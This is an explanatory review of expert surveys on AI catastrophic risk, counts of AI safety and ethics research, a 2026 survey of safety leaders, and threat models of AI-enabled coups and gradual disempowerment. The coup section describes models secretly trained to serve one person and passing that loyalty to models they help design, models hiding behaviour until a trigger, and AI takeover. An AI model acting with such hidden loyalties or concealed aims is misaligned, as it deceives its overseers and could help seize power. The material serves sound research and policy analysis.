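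AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and promised the results "soon", but doesn't appear to have published them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) still uses the 2023 figures for comparison. Kauk asked 241 language models the same extinction question, but their answers probably reflect published surveys, so they aren't independent evidence. Both large surveys of researchers predate the break-ins of July 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

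### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 replied.

Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The UCL survey shows a similar division. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it was inevitable. The second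 group was much more likely to name hype.

In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The statements are compatible because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but a campaigner on either side could quote just one of the figures.

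Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea, used in MIRI's argument, that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to seek resources and avoid interference. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

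Field tested this more directly by having some respondents read a short argument for taking AI risk seriously and others an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed. One passage is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, but the result doesn't support the idea that better information would settle the dispute. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, too few to represent their field, though a 2026 survey of 59 safety leaders covers some of its most influential people.

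### What counts as a catastrophe

Surveys that compare many risks come closer to a ranking. In a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

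For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who gave 20 points to each level would have an average severity of 3. If organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, the five most severe were:

1. dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident;
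2. competitive dynamics, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems;
3. weapons and cyberattacks;
4. concentration of power and unfair distribution of AI's benefits;
5. false or misleading information.

The order means little, because the averages ranged only from 3.49 to 3.44. Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe would change the list. The experts gave misaligned AI, which isn't in the top five, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 12.8% for false information. When they picked their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure but 20th by severity.

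Experts in the study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the threshold of a million deaths, and an expert could expect AI to cause $100 billion in losses without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

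The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent estimates, from May and June 2026. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The table compares some of the experts' estimates with those from the other surveys.

| Outcome | Deadline | Estimate | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
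| Dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | Grace and colleagues |

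The groups and deadlines differ, so the estimates don't form a single scale. The last estimate also includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. A headline that "experts expect an AI catastrophe" could refer to an event that kills 50 people or one that kills 800 million.

The typical expert attributes about two-thirds of the century's global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. If progress is slow, the share is 30%, so someone who expects slow progress has more reason to put pandemics or nuclear war first. Rapid progress also makes political harm more likely. The experts gave it roughly a 25% chance of turning two of the eight largest democracies authoritarian by 2040.

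### Which research would help

None of these estimates shows where additional money should go. Saeri and colleagues did ask what would happen if organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective measures. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by 10 percentage points, to 7%, while the estimates for five other risks, including inequality and environmental harm, stayed above 10%. But the study didn't specify the measures or their cost.

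In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked more directly about spending. They invited 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so. The specialists scored each area from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion in economic damage, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

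| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing whether models can help with weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
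| 44 | Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 74 | Why oversized neural networks can still learn well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training methods favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The specialists preferred practical tests of dangerous abilities to theories of how neural networks learn. Importance alone is a poor guide to spending. Access control, for example, tied for third in importance among all the areas, but the specialists doubted that $10 million would achieve much there. A funder with $500 million might reasonably rank it far higher for funding.

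The exact order is fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, the area would have dropped to sixth.

The ranking omits all 20 areas of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy because each received two or fewer ratings on at least one question, not because the specialists judged this research less useful. Most of the specialists worked in machine learning or computer science, and O'Brien and colleagues had encouraged them to rate only what they knew. A funder who consulted the final table would find nothing on bias, even though research on bias was among the 105 original options.

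### Should policy rely on these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of AI existential risk make speculation look like measurement. Governments have to choose which threats to prepare for, and they don't prepare much for an alien invasion even though nobody can rule one out. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, and insurers can count past car crashes. Nobody has comparable laws or records for predicting how companies, governments and superintelligent machines would behave.

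The surveys provide some of the best evidence for this criticism. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents gave the first a 50% chance of happening by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116, even though the two events sound almost identical.

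Probabilities of extinction may be even less stable. In an experiment discussed by AI Impacts, one group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before estimating extinction risk in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual question. Grace doubts that this effect explains the 5% median, because someone who meant 0.0001% would probably enter 0 or 1. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

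Grace's main reply is that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that decides to speed up AI, or to regulate it, is already guessing how large the benefits and dangers will be. Even ignoring the risk of an alien invasion depends on a rough judgement that one is very unlikely. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The surveys also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. But Grace doesn't consider the forecasts very reliable, and thinks they often justify urgent further study more than acting on the exact numbers.

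How precisely a government needs to estimate the risk depends on what it is deciding. Suppose a safety measure would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, the figure US regulators generally use, a measure costing $100 billion is worthwhile as long as the risk is above 0.0125%. The researchers' median of 5% could be 400 times too high and the measure would still pay for itself. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is also above that threshold.

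But a long worldwide halt to AI development that cost $100 trillion would be worth it only if the risk were above 12.5%. That is higher than the researchers' median estimate of 5%, but far below Geoffrey Irving's 50%.

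## What published safety research works on

O'Brien and colleagues' ranking of research areas includes, near the top, tests of whether models can help with weapons of mass destruction or secretly pursue their own goals ("scheming"). Few researchers publish on either subject at the main AI conferences. Three large counts of the literature show which subjects researchers publish on instead, and how rarely AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together or discuss each other's ideas.

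### A count of conference papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro collected papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers and sorted them into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. It classed unclear cases as ethics or safety. A newer version of the model then checked the 8,374 papers in those two classes and removed any that treated ethics or safety as a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

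The conferences accepted only 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total. The share was 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, when they accepted 1,282 safety papers. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. The number of ethics papers still almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, because the conferences grew. If safety distracted researchers from ethics, it only slowed the growth of ethics research.

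The table shows the main topics of the safety papers, along with four rare ones.

| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Robustness against deliberate attacks | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
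| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% |

The three largest topics account for 72% of safety papers, while the four rarest account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Scalable oversight, monitoring, the theory of how agents make decisions, and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave also bear on loss of control, and adding them brings the total from 28 papers to 199, or 9%. Silva and Oduro therefore go too far in concluding that the catastrophic risks used to argue for the field in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. Papers on other topics might also touch on these risks, for example when a red-teaming paper tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. But few papers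 take a catastrophic danger as their main subject.

As chatbots spread, work on attacking or constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. The share on the theory of agents, which was central to the early field, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The number of papers on it barely changed, from six to about eight, while the rest of the field grew.

Silva and Oduro checked the classification with a different language model. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about which papers to keep at the first stage, but on only 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. Cohen's kappa for the second kind of decision was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the researchers reviewed 34 of these disagreements and judged the original model right in 29. The exact totals are therefore less certain than the steep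 rise.

### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11% of the safety abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. But the model was instructed not to count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people, so an abstract whose only mention of harm was human extinction would fall among the other 89%. The comparison mainly shows how often researchers discuss harm to particular people or groups.

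Safety researchers relied on automated measurements in about 94% of their papers. They studied people in about 1% and used evidence from deployed systems in 0.8%. Ethics researchers studied people about ten times as often.

Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as a detail of a dataset. None named Black communities. Silva and Oduro interpret this through the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats white, middle-class men as representative of all humanity and Black and Indigenous people as less than human. They argue that the usual definition of AI safety repeats this pattern, because some dangers count as catastrophes for humanity while the harm that AI does to Black people counts as "bias". In their view, this distinction depends on who suffers rather than on how severe the harm is.

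Several papers found that some safety measures, including filters for toxic language and some alignment training, disadvantage people who speak African American English. The researchers still described this as an ethics problem. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions produce part of this result, since they normally classify social bias as ethics. They therefore also examined where the papers appeared. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers on race but only 2.5% of all papers.

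This is good evidence that safety researchers seldom treat racial harm as their subject, but it doesn't establish why. Extinction would kill people of every race, so someone could rank it first just by counting deaths. Safety abstracts also seldom mention any group of people, so the absence of race may be part of a general habit of writing about models. Counting how often they mention women, children or disabled people would help separate these explanations. The argument is strongest for safety measures such as filters. A filter that blocks harmless messages because of the writer's dialect works badly, whatever one thinks about extinction.

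### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics. They searched the titles and abstracts of 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) contained both.

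Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two authors from the same field. This share is the study's measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves.

To judge that figure, one needs to know what chance alone would produce. Roytburg and Miller found that the real figure was significantly higher than the results of randomly shuffling the labels, but they don't give those results. Their other figures imply an answer. Of the collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. So out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the fields. Each collaboration has two places, and safety authors filled about 55% of them. If people had paired up at random, the share of collaborations within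 one field would have been:

0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51

If researchers paired at random, about half of collaborations would therefore be within one field. Collaborations between the fields were about a third as common as they would be under random pairing.

The method creates part of this gap. Roytburg and Miller classify authors by their papers, so two people who write a safety paper together both become more likely to count as safety authors. In most specialities, researchers also work mainly with each other. A comparison with two other branches of AI, such as computer vision and language processing, would show whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

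Roytburg and Miller's other measures show less separation. Chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9% of possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But in an earlier version of the paper, the figure for pairs of ethics authors is only 15.0%, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

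Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the fields depend on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the fields. The figure is still 86.4% when authors are assigned to fields at random, so it mostly reflects how much the whole network depends on its best-connected members.

About half of the authors with two or more papers used keywords from both lists. This supports the argument in *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) that a simple division into two camps is an inaccurate model of the debate. The overlap can be superficial, though, because the lists class "transparency" as an ethics term and the related term "interpretability" as a safety term.

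### Whether the fields discuss each other

Researchers can discuss another field's ideas without co-writing papers with its members. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for such discussion in 1,775 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences. The safety papers came from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and included preprints, which researchers post online before peer review.

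OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement measured how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields. Integration measured how far it combined the concerns of both. Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
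|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: little or no discussion of the other field | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: both sets of concerns appear, but not the disagreements | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging: the paper faces the disagreements and looks for shared work | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation: the paper rejects the other field's approach | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |

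Of the papers, 95.4% were disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 were in coexistence, 59 in bridging and 32 in confrontation. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, for example by arguing that worries about losing control assume AI systems work better than they do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score doesn't show that anyone refused. Someone who writes about helping an image classifier cope with blurred photographs may have no reason to discuss AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also see some benefit in disengagement, because it lets people do technical work without first settling divisive questions. The drawback is that each field can keep a distorted view of the other.

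The scoring was uncertain. The two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed outside disengagement. Cohen's kappa between their scores and the model's was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check of the model's scoring.

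They also checked only 100 of the more than 3,300 disengaged papers. If the model misclassified 2% of that group, about 67 papers would belong in other modes, which is more than it put in critical bridging. Disengagement would still be by far the largest mode, but comparisons among the small ones could change.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether tests measure what they are supposed to, how to teach human values to machines, and how to prevent misuse. They often have different uses for the answers. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can use to challenge the decision, while a safety researcher may want to monitor what a model is planning.

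Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest joint work on several subjects, including conflicts between safeguards. They cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, a problem that neither field can solve alone. They also suggest studying interactions among many AI systems. Only six of the 163 papers covered these interactions, although Critch expected them to produce some of the hardest risks.

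### How the definition of safety changes the totals

The two conference studies define safety differently. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appeared in both. They classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers as safety. They classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. Over the six years, there were almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers under the narrower definition, but almost equal numbers under the broader one.

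*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) used a different broad definition of safety that includes discrimination, hate speech and misinformation. Its keyword search classed about 12% of papers at leading conferences in 2025 as safety research, nearly twice Silva and Oduro's share. The table shows how the three definitions would probably classify four hypothetical papers.

| Subject of the paper | Silva | Roytburg and Miller | Chalkidis and Søgaard |
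|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias in a chatbot | Ethics | Ethics | Safety |
| An image classifier that copes with blurred photographs | Reliability | Safety | Not counted |
| How a language model stores facts | Safety | Safety | Not counted |
| Stopping a chatbot from helping to build a weapon | Safety | Safety | Safety |

Safety has overtaken ethics only if interpretability and monitoring (the third row) count as safety research. They made up about 417 of the 1,282 safety papers in 2025, and without them safety's share would be 4.3%, below the 6.0% for ethics. A reader who regards interpretability as basic science about models could reasonably say that safety hasn't overtaken ethics.

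In an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) defined the field even more broadly. They searched two databases for machine learning papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", added some influential work from elsewhere, and kept 383 papers published by November 2023. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training pictures, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly.

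"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that AI safety continues an older tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation. It argues that defining the field by existential risk could exclude researchers who have other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general. It does not call for researchers to stop studying existential risk.

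The review's search was likely to return a broad range of papers, because "robust" is a common word in papers about noisy data, whether or not the researchers see themselves as part of AI safety. The review also left out most preprints and forums such as LessWrong, where many people who fear extinction discuss their work. It shows that much safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it can't show what the people who worry most about extinction are working on.

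### Why so few papers name extinction

The people who warn about extinction are mostly not the people who write conference papers. Few of the AI researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, so probably many people who write red-teaming papers never thought it should come first. Few conference papers directly study weapons, cyberattacks or dangerous capabilities either, though Saeri and colleagues' experts put these among the most important AI risks.

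One explanation is that this work appears elsewhere. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. OpenAI itself published its tests of Astra's hacking ability. A company also has good reason not to publish details of how its model could help with a pathogen. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that leading AI companies gave increasing attention to cyberattacks and weapons in their technical documents. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers and governing bodies, which can test models without writing conference papers.

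However, companies' research papers are too few to close the gap. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 relevant papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Even if Silva and Oduro's count missed all 80, and all of them dealt with scheming, dangerous capabilities, control or biological risk, adding them would raise these subjects' share from 1.3% to just under 5%. The 80 papers exclude work by independent groups such as METR and anything published after July 2024.

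Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, including work posted on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, much as conference authors do. But the study excluded system cards, the reports on new models in which companies describe many of their tests for dangerous capabilities. Publication elsewhere is therefore a better explanation for the shortage of papers about these tests than for the shortage of papers about control.

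Another explanation is that researchers develop general methods to prevent extinction but don't mention that purpose. A person who fears a deceptive superintelligence might study how small models store information, hoping eventually to detect lies in large ones, but the abstract would describe only the small models. Hendrycks and his colleagues made a similar choice when they wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academics. Strauss and colleagues also trace alignment and testing research to concern about existential risk, though they think this concern has drawn attention away from harms in everyday use.

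Whatever a researcher's motive, someone has to test interpretability on a model that deceives to find out whether it can expose one. Researchers sometimes train models to misbehave for this purpose and call them "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. Silva and Oduro found only three papers whose main topic was model organisms. Some interpretability papers may include such tests without making them the main topic, but the small number suggests that peer-reviewed research has seldom tested general methods against the behaviour that worries safety researchers most.

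A further explanation is that researchers choose what they can measure and publish, as Amodei and colleagues did openly in 2016. A doctoral student can attack a public chatbot, count how often the attack works and write up the results within months. Testing whether a model could help make a pathogen requires biologists and strict security. Chalkidis and Søgaard think researchers prefer harms that are easy to recognise in a piece of text or an image, partly because academic careers depend on publishing. They add that universities tend to follow the companies, which have more money and computing power. Strauss and colleagues similarly argue that tests can cover only what researchers already know how to measure.

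Chalkidis and Søgaard found that research also neglects present harms that develop slowly, as expected if ease of measurement matters this much. Only 10 of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025 dealt with AI's effects on thinking and mental health. They found two on addiction to AI and none on the loss of skills through relying on it. A preference for present harms over extinction can't explain this neglect, since these harms are already appearing. Companies also have little commercial reason to study how to make people use their products less. Chalkidis and Søgaard say their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception, but the pattern fits it well.

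Ease of measurement is probably the biggest reason some topics dominate, while papers on dangerous capabilities are scarce largely because that work is published elsewhere. A government that wants independent evidence about these dangers will find little in conference proceedings and will have to rely heavily on the companies' own reports. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved outside researchers access to records of how AI systems behave in use, with legal protection for the companies that share them. These records could help researchers study both chatbots that foster addiction and agents that evade their supervisors.

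## The 2026 survey of safety leaders and the risk of human takeover with AI

In February 2026, some leaders in AI safety answered a survey about where the field should put more effort. They were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risk, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers. On average, they wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power and slightly less on the danger of AI systems seizing power for themselves, which AI safety has traditionally put first.

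### What the leaders answered

The safety leaders' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, because nine people gave 70% or more. The question covered all causes and combined two different outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad. The 25% is therefore not strictly comparable with the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023. The leaders are almost certainly more worried than those researchers, but this is to be expected because people who think the risk is small rarely choose to work on reducing it.

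Respondents then said whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin", from much less (−2) to much more (+2). Human takeover with AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents chose more or much more. Work on making the future better, beyond mere survival, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, which is very close to neutral. If eight people had each answered one step higher, the average would have been about zero.

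The leaders were judging the value of an extra dollar or researcher, so their answers don't mean that they consider a human dictator more dangerous than a misaligned superintelligence. Misaligned AI already gets far more money and researchers. One estimate from within effective altruism is that the movement and the AI safety field put 10 to 100 times as much into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of human power. Suppose misaligned AI is 10 times as large a problem but gets 50 times the resources. If the two problems are equally tractable, the three-factor method that funders use implies that an extra dollar does five times as much good on human takeover.

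A separate survey of 16 people at the summit had a similar result. They ranked nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work on anything. Concentration of human power came first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. So few volunteers may not represent even the people at the summit.

The average for misaligned AI also conceals a difference between respondents who expect highly capable AI sooner and those who expect it later. In the main survey, respondents estimated when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. Respondents who gave 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates wanted substantially less. Someone who expects such AI in 2029 may doubt that alignment research will be ready in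 time, whereas someone who expects it in 2040 may think current researchers will probably manage. People with earlier dates also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

In another question, respondents could pick up to three of 14 areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of 58 respondents. If everyone had picked three areas at random, each area would have got about 21%. Respondents could have left out technical research because it is already the best-funded part of the field or because they doubt it will work, and the survey doesn't distinguish these reasons.

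### Whether the invitations shaped the result

After the results came out, a critic objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one set of ideas, polled them, and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. The critic added that, before the poll, the organisers had given these people a reading list in which prominent members of the same circle promoted work on human takeover. The critic guessed that the circle represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed five groups with different outlooks: MIRI and its allies, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers, people who study AI's effects on whole societies, and Anthropic's staff. One attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented.

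The organisers accepted the point about selection and agreed that the agenda and some popular memos had emphasised human takeover. But they had soon started ordering the memos by attendees' votes. Memos arguing for more work on the dangers of obedient AI did very well, while some that the organisers had highlighted did less well. The organisers also thought that many people had answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though they didn't have complete data on this.

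This is a reasonable defence of the reading list, but it does little to answer the complaint about invitations, since people invited because they hold an idea would also vote for memos that promote it. The survey is good evidence of what an influential circle thinks. The circle's views had started to shift before the summit. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs to its list of the most pressing problems.

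The critic also thought the question about resources was confusing. Some respondents may have wanted every area to grow. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so that more work on human takeover would mean taking resources from another area, and work on misaligned AI had the most resources to take.

### How a small group could take over with AI

A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups explains why obedient AI could be dangerous. It concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The argument runs roughly as follows:

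1. Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and workers can strike.
2. Advanced AI could replace these people with systems that obey a single person.
3. The loyalty might be open, as when a president orders that military robots put presidential commands first. It might also be secret. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to serve him covertly, and that model could build the same loyalty into the models it helps to design, until some of them control weapons.
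4. A few people may have sole access to the most capable models. They could set millions of copies to work on planning a takeover while nobody else had anything comparable.
5. They wouldn't need to control the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.
6. Once in power, they could replace strikers, and even their own supporters, with machines.

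In this account, every AI system obeys the person it serves, so better methods for making models follow instructions might help the plotters. Researchers who accept the argument would study how to detect secret loyalties, how to stop insiders from tampering with training, and how to monitor what a company's own leaders ask its models to do. Much of this work would also help against misaligned AI, because a model has to hide its aims whether it secretly serves its maker or itself. Researchers have already trained experimental models to conceal a behaviour until a particular trigger appears.

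Another option is to train models to refuse to help with a coup. But a model that resists illegitimate orders has to judge which orders are legitimate, and if it judges badly, its developers may be unable to correct it. A model that always accepts correction avoids this problem, but whoever controls it can misuse it.

The case for the new priority also depends on how bad a human takeover would be. One of the report's authors argued that the work would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter replied that, on those numbers, a coup might be beneficial. If a human ruler ended the race to build AI and so prevented an AI takeover, the coup would be an improvement as long as the chance of AI takeover without it was more than 10%.

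Another of the report's defenders answered this well. Plotters have to trust their AI systems with enormous power, so misaligned systems could easily keep it. If the systems hand it over as instructed, alignment was probably going well, and the coup has mostly replaced futures in which nobody would have taken over. A coup in one country also might not end an international race. Still, the exchange shows why researchers should check how each measure against coups affects the risk from misaligned AI. Audits of models reduce both risks, but a leader who responds to the fear of a rival's coup by installing allies at an AI company and speeding up development could increase both.

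People who want to improve the very long-term future have a further reason to hesitate about the shift, because extinction is permanent, whereas dictatorships have usually ended, often because the dictator died. Supporters of the shift reply that advanced AI might let a ruler live indefinitely or enforce the same policies forever. They also point out that alignment looks more promising than it did a decade ago, since models now understand vague requests well, and that American political institutions look weaker. But some of the shift may have social causes, since it is easier to build a coalition around concentration of power than around extinction.

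### Losing influence without a rebellion

Both kinds of takeover involve someone or something seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose power without anyone seizing it. They start with why economies, governments and cultures serve people. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and also by being needed. American workers earn about 60% of national income, and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so companies have to attract both. Governments benefit from healthy, educated citizens because they tax what those citizens earn.

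If AI gradually became better and cheaper than people at almost every job, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. As wages disappeared, sales to people would become a smaller part of the economy. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies could more easily ignore their citizens, as governments funded by oil can. Machines would replace the police officers who might have refused to attack a crowd. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

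Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or state benefits while AI systems direct a growing share of the world's resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live. They also cite Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of extinction through this kind of gradual handover at 50%.

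The obvious remedies for gradual disempowerment can create other risks. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. A state strong enough to hold back the AI industry might also be easier to use for a coup, so measures against gradual disempowerment can conflict with measures against human takeover.

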